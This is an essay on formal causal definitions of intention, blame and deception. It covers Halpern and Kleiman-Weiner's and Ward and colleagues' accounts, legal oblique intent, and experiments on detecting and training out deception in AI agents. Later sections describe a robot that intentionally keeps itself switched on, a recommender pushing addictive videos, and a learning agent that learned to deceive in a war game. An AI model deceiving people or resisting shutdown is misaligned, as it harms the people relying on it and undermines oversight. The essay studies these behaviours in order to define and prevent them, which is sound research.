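# Formal causal definitions of intention and deception for AI agents, and their critics

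## Intention and blame in causal models: Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner

An agent's intention is the purpose with which it acts. It may foresee many effects of an action but act for the sake of only some. A dentist who drills a tooth intends to remove decay and merely foresees causing pain. Philosophers and lawyers have long tried to define this difference. One family of answers uses a counterfactual test: would the agent still have had reason to act if the effect were going to happen anyway? The dentist would still drill if the pain were coming regardless, but not if the decay were about to disappear by itself. Since 2018 computer scientists have formalized this test with artificial agents in mind, and some have based a definition of deception on it.

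The difference matters because people generally blame an agent more for harm it aimed at than for harm it foresaw, and because some crimes, such as genocide, require a particular purpose. Kamm, in *Intention and Genocide* (2025), examines how far a counterfactual test can settle whether an act had genocidal intent when it also served military defence. AI systems raise a further difficulty because they negotiate, advise and adapt to obstacles but are not legal persons. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that courts can handle this because the law has always used intent to allocate blame and manage risk, never simply to report someone's inner life. Courts still need a criterion for applying it. Duff's 1990 legal definition, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies to trained agents, requires that the agent want the outcome, believe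 that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief, which is the hard part to establish.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future (someone intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book), the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. These do not always occur together. Suppose a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern keeps pumping after he learns that the water contains poison. According to the encyclopedia, he poisons the household intentionally, although he does not intend the harm. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) mainly aim to define the intention with which an agent acts, and their account does not cover intention for the future.

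### Causal models and actual cause

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on others. Their running example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Let A be 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if he does not. Let O₁ be 1 if the five die, and O₂ be 1 if the man on the side track dies. The equations are O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A. Whatever leads the agent to pull the lever or not is among the background factors, which the model does not explain. A setting is a complete assignment of values to those factors (they call it a "context"). The models contain no causal loops, so a setting and the equations together determine every variable.

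An intervention replaces a variable's equation, for instance by fixing the variable to one value. If O₁ = 0 replaces O₁ = 1 − A and A stays at 0, the agent does nothing and the five survive anyway. No real lever could have this effect, but one can still compute what would follow from it, and the theory of intention depends on such computations.

The equations in a causal model don't show which effect of an action the agent intended. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, give the example of smoking, which causes both pleasure and lung damage. The model has an arrow from smoking to each effect, but nothing marks either effect as the reason for smoking. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent the missing information as an epistemic state. This consists of a probability distribution over the causal models and settings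 the agent thinks possible, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete outcome according to how much the agent likes it. Halpern and Meir Friedenberg later returned to the subject in *Intents in Actions* (2025), which Compagno and Zennaro cite on the need to take the agent's epistemic state into account.

The 2018 account analyzes moral responsibility in terms of causation, blameworthiness and intention. It takes its definition of causation from Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, call this definition "perhaps the most prominent" in current use, though Halpern is not a neutral judge. The definition handles cases with a backup cause, where the simpler test of whether Y would have happened without X gives the wrong answer. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy would have thrown and shattered it if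 she had not. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the simpler test. Halpern and Pearl allow other variables to be held at their actual values. If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause. The definition also requires that the cause and effect both happened, and that the cause contain nothing superfluous. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing is not a further cause. The definitions of blameworthiness and intention do not depend on these details, and the shorter version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner published in conference proceedings omits them.

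### Degrees of blame

Actual causation concerns what happened. Blameworthiness, as the paper defines it, concerns what one could expect before the act. Take an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ. The first quantity is the rise in the outcome's probability:

δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

This cannot be all. Suppose Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. He does nothing and Tom dies. Here δ is 1, the maximum, yet few people would blame Bob. So the alternative's extra cost has to reduce the blame:

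blame for φ, relative to a′ = δ × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N

Here c is an action's expected cost in effort, time, danger or distress, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The modeller chooses N, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces blame. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest score that any alternative yields.

In one of the paper's cases, six people will die if the agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with probability only 0.2. He leaves it alone. If the two actions have equal costs, his degree of blameworthiness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth death and 1 − 1 = 0 for the other five. He had a better option, but he is blameworthy only for what it would have changed. If pulling the lever had cost him 3 units more than leaving it alone, with N = 10, the 0.8 would fall to 0.8 × 7/10 = 0.56.

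The probabilities used to assign blame need not be the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug may sincerely think it safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had. Blame is harder to assign in groups. If each fisherman in an overfished bay is nearly certain that the others will overfish, his own restraint would change almost nothing, so his blame score is close to 0, while the fleet's is close to 1. Friedenberg and Halpern, in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), address this by scoring the group first and then dividing the blame among its members by the Shapley value, a standard game theory rule for sharing out a joint result.

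If costs are ignored, the formula makes the man who pulls the lever in the trolley problem blameworthy to degree 1 for the death on the side track, just as if he had wanted that person dead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this but concede that many people would rather call him "responsible" than "blameworthy". In their account, only the third ingredient, intention, can distinguish him from a murderer.

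### Intending to affect an outcome

On the simplest counterfactual test, an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a case in which this test fails. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. If Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth nothing, and prison is worth -200, the test correctly implies that he intends only Rufus's death. He would not plant the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it made no difference to whether Sibella died. The test fails if he instead values each death at 50. He would then plant the bomb to kill Sibella even if Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack, and to kill Rufus even if Sibella were certain to die anyway, so the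 test absurdly implies that he intends neither death.

The repair is to consider sets of outcomes. Let REF(a) be the reference set, the alternative actions with which one compares a. An agent who does a intends to affect a set of variables O if some set O′ that includes O (it may be O itself) meets two conditions:

1. If the variables in O′ were guaranteed the values that a would give them, some action in REF(a) would have at least as high an expected utility as a has.
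2. No smaller set contained in O′ passes that same test.

Once the variables in O′ have the values the agent wants, he has no further motive for doing a. Enlarging O to O′ lets the definition handle Louis's case. Suppose each death is worth 50 to him and a 5 per cent chance of prison lowers the expected value of planting the bomb by 10, so that planting it is worth 50 + 50 − 10 = 90. If Rufus's death alone were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 50, and Louis would still prefer to plant the bomb. The same is true of Sibella's death alone. If both deaths were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 100, and he would prefer that. Louis therefore intends to affect each of the two outcomes, because guaranteeing both removes his motive and guaranteeing only one does not.

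The minimality condition excludes side effects from what an agent intends. In the version where Louis cares only about Rufus, guaranteeing both deaths would keep him at home, but so would guaranteeing Rufus's death alone, so Sibella's death is not in the minimal set. In the trolley case, if each death counts as −1, pulling the lever is worth −1 and not pulling is worth −5. If the five were safe anyway, not pulling would be worth 0, and the agent would not pull. If instead the man on the side track were bound to die anyway, not pulling would be worth −6, and the agent would still pull. The agent therefore intends to affect the fate of the five but not that of the one.

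*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the definition to games with several agents. In its example, a patrolling robot obstructs another robot but acts only for its own payoff, so it does not intend the obstruction.

Lawyers may find the minimality condition too lenient. Ashton (2021) tests it on a case from the Law Commission, in which a man plants a bomb on his own aeroplane to collect the insurance. He would leave the bomb at home if the payout were guaranteed. The deaths of passengers and crew add nothing to his motive, so the definition does not count them as directly intended. But the deaths are practically certain, and under the UK doctrine of oblique intent, foreseeing such a side effect can be enough for murder. Ashton therefore adds a separate definition of oblique intent to the framework. That seems right, since loosening the minimality condition would also imply that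 the rescuer in the trolley case intends to kill.

All of this applies to actions that the agent performed on purpose, which the paper tests for separately. The agent must have had at least two actions open to him, and none can have had a higher expected utility than the one he performed. In another story, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis thought it very unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle, so running him over had a lower expected utility than not doing so. He did not run him over on purpose, and so did not intend the death. The test assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which later critics reject and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves list as a concern. They support the assumption with experiments in which more people approved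 of pulling the lever when more lives were at stake on the main track. Those experiments measured what people find permissible, not what they take an agent to intend.

### The choice of reference set

An earlier version of the theory, by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, compared an action with every alternative. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) identifies the reference set as an important difference in the 2018 definition, and an example shows why the change was needed. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and running any programme costs him 1. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, so it is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, so it is worth 2 + 5 − 1 = 6. Doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses programme 1. The table gives the value of each alternative once some of programme 1's results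 are guaranteed. An alternative defeats programme 1 when its value reaches 8.

| Guaranteed in advance | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 9 |

If the alternative is programme 2, Daniel intends to affect only the schools, because guaranteeing the schools is enough to make him switch. Adding "doing nothing" as a second alternative does not change this, since programme 2 still reaches 9. If doing nothing is the only alternative, he intends to affect both the schools and the clinics, which is the answer Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want.

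Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the objection that modellers can pick the verdict by choosing the reference set. Their reply is partly computational, since the number of possible actions can be very large. They also hold that people often compare their action with a default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects of them, and they argue that the set should sometimes include a moral alternative. In one example, an agent can save George (worth 10 − 1 = 9 to him), save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes (20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5), or do nothing. He saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends only to save George. Adding the option of saving Tom and Jim changes the verdict, and he now also intends to spare his shoes, because he would have saved the other two if his shoes were guaranteed to be safe.

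A third example makes the best case for the reference set. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down one that pays the same and pleases his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her. Both answers are correct, since the first explains why he works at all and the second why he took this job. Read that way, the reference set is part of the question. But the worry remains in a dispute, because a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each choose a sensible set and get a different intention. The paper offers considerations for choosing between the sets, but no rule that would settle the matter.

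### Intending to bring about an outcome

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it takes. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a lung because nothing else could save the patient, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition, for intending a particular outcome. An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if he intends to affect O by doing a, he thinks a might result in O = o, and o gives him the highest expected utility of all the values of O that he thinks a might produce. The surgeon thinks both cure and death are possible and prefers cure, so he intends to cure the patient.

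The definition selects the best possible outcome, however improbable, so it counts someone who buys a lottery ticket as intending to win the top prize. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" is the more natural word, and that a hopeful person may be content with any of several good outcomes. They recommend the definition mainly for actions whose results are certain or nearly certain. Faults in this step partly motivated a 2024 revision of the theory. One is that an agent can count as intending an outcome it does not believe it can influence.

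An agent can also intend and cause a death without being blameworthy for it, the reverse of the trolley case. In an example from Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, not knowing that a third man, Black, was ready to make him shoot Smith if he had not. Jones intends the death and causes it, because Smith would have lived if Jones had not poisoned him and Black had still not stepped in. But if Black's success is assigned a probability of 1, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0, since no choice of his would have made the death less likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. They add a more realistic case, in which Jones votes for a candidate whom the army plans to install even if the candidate loses. If the army were certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the result would again be 0, but they think it unreasonable to treat the army's success as certain.

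### The looped track

The hardest case for the definition is a variant of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main track ahead of the five. If the agent diverts the trolley, it stops only because it hits the man on the loop. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible than in the original case, and a natural explanation is that the agent uses the man's body as a means. One would expect a theory of intention to distinguish the two cases.

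Whether the agent intends the man's death depends on the model's variables. Suppose one variable represents the trolley hitting the man, and the hit causes two others, his death and the trolley stopping in time. Each death again counts as −1, so pulling the lever is worth −1. If the hit is guaranteed, the trolley stops whether or not the agent pulls, so not pulling is also worth −1 and he has no reason to pull. If only the death is guaranteed, the five still die unless he pulls, so not pulling is worth −6. The agent therefore intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend him to die. If the hit and the death are instead merged into one variable, the death itself stops the trolley. Guaranteeing the death then makes not pulling as good as pulling, so the agent intends to kill.

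Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not treat this as a defect. They point out that causation and blame also depend on the choice of model, and that people can disagree about which model is right. They say the merged model suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This ties the choice of variables to how the agent sees the situation, as a theory of intention should. But almost anyone can imagine a man surviving a collision, if only by a miracle, and a modeller who separates every harm from the event that causes it could clear many killers of intending a death. For example, a gunman who shoots a guard to get past him needs the guard out of the way, so in a model with separate variables for the guard's collapse and death, he intends only the collapse.

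## Intentionally causing an outcome: the 2024 definition

The 2018 account is better at identifying the variables an agent acts to influence than the particular outcomes it aims for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) aims to fix this. It keeps the counterfactual test and the reference set, but defines when an agent intentionally causes an outcome in a particular setting. It reaches this definition in three steps.

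### One outcome, several outcomes, particular settings

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make that other action at least as good for the agent. Suppose Bob values the payout at 100, the garage at 60 and Alice's car at nothing. Burning the garage is then worth 40 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If leaving it alone also brought the payout, that would be worth 100, which is more than 40, so he intends to cause the payout. If leaving it alone also destroyed the car, that would still be worth 0, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

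This version fails when an agent has several reasons, as the simplest test did when Louis wanted both Rufus and Sibella dead. Another Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so giving is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If one benefit were guaranteed, she would still give, because keeping her money would be worth only 4. If two were guaranteed, she would keep her money, because that would be worth 8. Ward and colleagues therefore adopt the 2018 repair, which counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a minimal set that passes the test. Any two of the benefits form such a set, so Alice intends each of the three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, a side effect that the minimality condition excludes. Oddly, the definition also implies that she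 does not intend all three benefits taken together, because the full set is not minimal.

Finally, the definition has to specify the settings in which the agent intends an outcome, because an agent can also get what it wants by chance. Suppose a spy in an enemy navy wants its submarines to sail into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. He finds out where it is and signals accordingly. He intentionally causes the submarines to go east only in the settings where the mines are in the east, and likewise for west. In some other settings, his signal never arrives and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted, but he did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever he signalled. The minimality condition therefore has to remove settings as well as outcomes.

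### The inequality

The full definition compares policies, which are rules that give the agent's action for each thing it may observe, such as "signal east if the mines are in the east, otherwise signal west". In the causal model, one variable is the agent's decision and one or more are its utility. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

Let π be the agent's policy and O a variable whose outcome interests us. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, a choice of settings W for the variables in Y, with e among those chosen for O, and an alternative policy π′ in the reference set, such that

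E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U with Y as under π in W]

and no smaller set of variables or settings would do. The left side is the expected utility of the agent's own policy. The right side is what the alternative would be worth if, in the chosen settings, the variables in Y had the values that π would have given them.

To compute the right side, one needs an intervention that applies only in some settings, which Ward and colleagues call a contextual intervention:

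- if the setting is among those chosen for a variable, the variable takes the value it would have had under π;
- in every other setting, the variable follows its usual equation.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also fix a variable at the value the agent's action would have given it, but in every setting the agent thinks possible. Fixing it in only some settings shows where guaranteeing that value matters.

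### A video recommender

A recommender system earns 1 whenever a viewer watches and 0 otherwise. Half of viewers want comedy and half want drama, and the system knows which. Viewers watch a video if it matches their preference or if it is addictive. The system always shows addictive videos, so every viewer watches and its policy has a value of 1. The table gives the value of four alternative policies when some viewers are guaranteed to watch. An alternative passes the test if its value reaches 1, and the last column lists the smallest group of viewers who must be guaranteed to watch for that to happen.

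| Alternative policy | No guarantee | Comedy fans guaranteed | Drama fans guaranteed | Both guaranteed | Whose watching the system intentionally causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Drama fans |
| Always drama | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Comedy fans |
| Always the unwanted genre | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Both |
| Always the preferred genre | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Ward and colleagues conclude that the system intentionally causes viewers to watch, because any other policy would be just as good if viewers were going to watch anyway. But in the last row, showing people what they prefer, which the paper calls the helpful policy, is already worth 1. The inequality holds with nothing fixed, so the smallest sufficient set is empty and this comparison yields no intention.

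This verdict is reasonable, as it was for the man who chose between two jobs, because "to make them watch" does not explain why the system shows addictive videos instead of videos people like. The table also fits the view in *Contrastive Intentions*, where Peet (2023) argues on philosophical grounds that intention always relates an agent and an action to an alternative. But the verdict is awkward for anyone using the definition to detect manipulation, because a regulator would care most about the comparison with the helpful policy. The definition is also ambiguous when the reference set contains both the helpful policy and "always comedy". The system still intentionally causes drama fans to watch if minimality is checked against one alternative at a time, but no intention remains if it is checked against the best available alternative, as in the 2018 definition.

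### The viewer who falls asleep

The same example shows two faults in the older definition of intending to bring about an outcome. Suppose that one viewer in five falls asleep with the app running, whatever it shows, and that the rest are split equally between comedy viewers and drama viewers. A video watched by someone awake is worth 1 to the system, and one that plays all night to a sleeper is worth 3. Showing addictive videos is now worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, while always showing comedy is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.

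The system intends to affect what viewers do, since guaranteeing the results of its policy would raise "always comedy" to 1.4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition then selects the best result the system thinks possible, which is a viewer who sleeps while the video plays. The system therefore counts as intending something it cannot influence, and as not intending viewers to watch awake, even though that is its only reason for showing addictive videos. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommended the definition mainly for actions with nearly certain results, but a system that serves many different viewers will rarely meet that condition.

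The 2024 definition gives the right answer in both cases. A guarantee for the sleepers adds nothing, because "always comedy" earns 3 from them anyway, so the minimality condition removes those settings. A guarantee for the drama fans raises "always comedy" from 1 to 1.4, so the system intentionally causes them to watch. Ward and colleagues also connect the two accounts by proving that if an agent intends to affect a variable, it intentionally causes that variable's outcome in at least one setting.

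### Intention requires causation

Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. This follows from the minimality condition. If the decision made no difference to the outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would add nothing, so the condition would exclude that setting. The result also gives a new explanation of why Louis, who accidentally runs over his uncle, does not intend the death. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are two different people, and hitting the pedestrian has no effect on the uncle.

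They infer from this theorem that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same whatever it did, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) repeats the claim. The claim is too strong, as a counterexample shows. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle that Billy would otherwise have broken. She values a broken bottle at 10 and Billy's not throwing at 10, and she loses 1 by throwing. Throwing is therefore worth 19. Not throwing is worth 10, because Billy then throws and breaks the bottle. It would still be worth 10 if only Billy's restraint were guaranteed, because the bottle would stay intact, or if only the breakage were guaranteed, because Billy would throw. If both were guaranteed, not throwing would be worth 20, more than throwing. Both outcomes therefore belong to the minimal set, and Suzy intentionally causes the bottle to break, although it would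 have broken anyway. This seems right. The example is consistent with the theorem itself, because her throw is an actual cause of the breakage.

### The graph test and instrumental goals

One can sometimes rule out an intention without knowing any numbers, using a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable that directly depends on it. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome's variable and on to its utility. In Bob's case, a path runs from the fire through the payout to his utility. An arrow also runs from the fire to Alice's car, but none leads from the car to his utility, so he cannot have intentionally caused the effect on the car. When a path does exist, the agent may or may not have intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues show only that, for any graph with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities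 makes the agent intentionally cause the outcome.

Tom Everitt and others had already found the same test for what they call an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable when, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would change if that variable alone responded as though the agent had made some other decision. The incentive concerns what an optimal agent could gain or lose through the variable, rather than the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, which are the subject of intention. Ward and colleagues still take the shared test to show that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to a further end.

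Their example is a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and each of the three steps costs 1, so the plan is worth 7. A policy that skips only the beans is worth −2, because there will be no coffee. If the beans were guaranteed, that policy would be worth 8, and the robot would prefer it. The robot therefore intentionally causes itself to have beans, and the same calculation applies to staying switched on. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the robot still intentionally causes both outcomes, because guaranteeing all three steps would make doing nothing worth 10, while guaranteeing only two would leave it worth 0.

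The definition appeals to AI safety researchers mainly because it can count a robot as intending to stay on even if nobody gave it a desire to. These researchers worry about systems that resist shutdown to complete an ordinary task. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, classes the definition among accounts that model intentions as instrumental goals, though it treats a consensus definition of intention as an open problem.

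### An exam and a job

The definition handles means better than some ends. Sander Beckers suggested a troublesome example to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. A student can study for an exam, which has a utility of −1 for her. Studying brings good grades, and good grades bring a job, each with a utility of 10. Her total utility is 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 if she studies and 0 if she doesn't. Intuitively, she intends to get both the grades and the job.

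| Guaranteed in advance | Value of not studying | Reaches 19? |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 10 | No |
| Good grades | 10 + 10 = 20 | Yes |
| Good grades and job | 20 | Yes, but the grades alone are enough |

The job alone fails the test because she would still study for the grades, and adding it to the grades is unnecessary because they bring the job anyway. So on the 2018 definition, she does not intend to get the job. The 2024 definition gives the same result. It allows outcomes to be fixed in some settings and not others, but that makes no difference here because nothing in the story is random, so there is only one setting.

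Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner respond by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which her grades cause and which is now worth 10. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job makes not studying worth 20, while guaranteeing only one of them makes it worth 10, so she now intends to get the job. The same repair works for the 2024 definition, but it is not very satisfying, because whether she intends to get the job should not depend on whether the modeller distinguished her grades from her sense of accomplishment.

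### The bomb on the plane

The plane bomber case tests the definition against the law. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, gives the owner a choice between planting the bomb and going shopping. The payout is worth 100 to him and shopping is worth 1. Ashton leaves the disvalue of the deaths open; suppose it is −10, so that planting the bomb is worth 90. If the payout were guaranteed whatever he did, shopping would be worth 101. If the explosion were guaranteed, bringing both the payout and the deaths, shopping would be worth 91. If only the deaths were guaranteed, it would be worth −9. He would therefore switch to shopping in the first two cases but not the third, so on the 2024 definition, as on the 2018 one, he intends the payout and the explosion but not the deaths.

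The deaths also show how an instrumental control incentive differs from an intention. A path runs from the bomb through the deaths to the owner's utility, which would be 10 higher if the passengers somehow survived. The owner therefore has an incentive to control whether they die, but he does not intentionally cause their deaths.

Ashton's more basic objection is that such calculations require a utility for every combination of outcomes, even impossible ones. The owner would have to assign a value to receiving a payout for a plane that never exploded, and it is unclear what that value should be. The objection applies equally to the 2024 definition.

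In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton lists twelve requirements for a legally useful definition. Ward and colleagues select seven and say their definition meets all but one.

| Requirement | Whether the 2024 definition meets it |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees the effect of its action | Yes, because the decision causes the outcome in the agent's own model |
| The outcome may be unlikely | Yes, because any probability above zero is enough |
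| Foreseeability and causation depend on the agent's view | Yes, because the model represents its beliefs |
| Intent does not depend on success | Yes, because intent depends on the agent's model and not on reality |
| Necessary means to an intended end are also intended | Yes, as with the explosion |
| Nearly certain side effects can be obliquely intended | No |
| Intending a future result requires commitment to act | Yes, because the agent commits itself to a policy |

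Two of these answers need qualifying. If the bomb is a dud, there is no payout, so the owner does not intentionally cause one in the setting that actually occurs. A charge of attempted fraud has to rest on the other settings he thought possible, in which the bomb works. The answer about commitment is limited because the model contains only one decision, the choice of policy. It cannot represent an agent that plans a crime on Monday and could still change its mind on Tuesday.

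The missing requirement is the one that matters most to the passengers. The American Model Penal Code has a category similar to the UK's oblique intent, for people who act "knowingly". Ashton's definition of oblique intent does not mention utility. Suppose an agent does a, intending outcome y. It obliquely intends a separate outcome x if at least one of these probabilities exceeds a threshold C, which the modeller sets between 0 and 1:

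- the probability of x if the agent does a;
- the probability of x if the agent does a and y occurs.

The second probability covers cases where the bomb is unreliable. If the bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, and the first probability is only 0.015. But if the owner gets his payout, the plane has exploded and everyone on it is dead, so the second probability is 1. He therefore obliquely intends the deaths however unreliable the bomb is. This matches the Law Commission's wording, which concerns what would happen if the defendant succeeded in his purpose.

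The extension is broad enough to imply that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton concedes is slightly strange. It also implies that the man who diverts the trolley obliquely intends the death on the side track, since that death is certain. Ashton accepts that some cases are beyond any theory of intent, and that the law needs separate doctrines, such as the defence of necessity, to excuse a surgeon who must do harm to save a life.

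Oblique intent can also apply to an AI system's designer rather than the system itself. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers a social media algorithm designer who directly intends only to show people interesting content. The designer may still indirectly intend to draw them away from other activities, and could reasonably foresee that some will become more isolated.

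## Deception defined by intention and belief

An agent can intentionally cause someone's decision without deceiving anyone. A shop that cuts its prices acts for the sake of its customers' choices, and does so openly. Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, therefore define deception by adding conditions on belief to a condition on intention. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, put the definition as follows. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if:

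1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the statement, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the statement.

"Intentionally causes" means much the same as it does in the 2024 account, namely that some other policy would serve S at least as well if T's decision were guaranteed.

### Belief as behaviour

Like intention, belief here depends on what an agent would do. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would act differently if it observed that the statement is false. A driver who takes the motorway believes it is open, since she would take another road if she saw it was closed. A man who always cycles shows no belief about whether the motorway is open, because he would cycle either way. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, which restates the definition, calls belief unidentifiable from behaviour in such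 cases.

This notion is looser than ordinary belief. A traveller who skips insurance acts as she would if she knew that nothing would go wrong, and she would buy it if she knew that something would. She therefore counts as believing that the trip will go well, even if she only thinks the premium is too high.

The definition excludes most honest errors. For example, a forecaster with a broken instrument predicts sun, and it rains. He would have predicted rain if he had observed that it was coming, so under the definition he believes his forecast and does not deceive anyone, even if he wanted people to rely on it.

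S can also deceive without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives Kant's example of packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. In another example, Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, so that Trofim will conclude that Pavel is going to Minsk. *Ethical Implications* describes a computer game character, built to deceive, that used misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8 per cent of the time, so checking its statements for falsehoods would miss most of its deception.

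### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, then T sees that choice and decides whether to attack. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S earns 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only its own policy, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats.

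| Policy of S | Value when strong | Value when weak | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with no attack on a weak S guaranteed | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending is better for S than honesty only because it keeps T from attacking when S is weak. If T were guaranteed not to attack a weak S, honesty would be the better policy, so a weak S intentionally causes T not to attack. The minimality condition excludes the same guarantee for a strong S, because T does not attack a strong S under either policy. T also falsely believes that a weak S is strong, since it does not attack, just as it would not if it had observed that S was strong, and it would attack if it had observed that S was weak. A weak S does not believe that it is strong, so it deceives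 T.

### Two ways of training an honest agent

The definition is precise enough for a program to check, and Sahbane and colleagues used it to compare two ways of keeping a learning agent honest. Path-specific objectives remove S's influence on T during training. In the war game, S is then trained only to choose the act that suits its type, so it learns the honest policy. Shielding keeps S's influence but checks each improved policy in every possible setting and rejects any that deceives T. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game, whereas an agent trained without them learned to deceive.

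The methods give different results in a second game. S sees a number X, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and sends T a number. T then bets on X. S gains if T bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more if T bet on the next number up (with 0 following 2). T does best to trust the reports even if S misreports on those occasions. With its influence removed, S cannot gain anything and learns nothing. With shielding, it learns to report X truthfully every time.

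A narrow definition has the advantage that an agent trained not to deceive can still inform and persuade. But both games are simple enough to solve by hand, and T's policy stayed fixed throughout. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and checking every setting would be impractical in a larger problem.

### Exploited beliefs and innocent mistakes

In the war game, T would have left S alone even without a signal, since S is strong nine times in ten. T learns nothing from a policy of always defending. So the weak S keeps T from losing a false belief rather than giving T one. This still seems to be deception, and it fits a definition listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under which a deceiver may cause someone to "persist in believing" something false.

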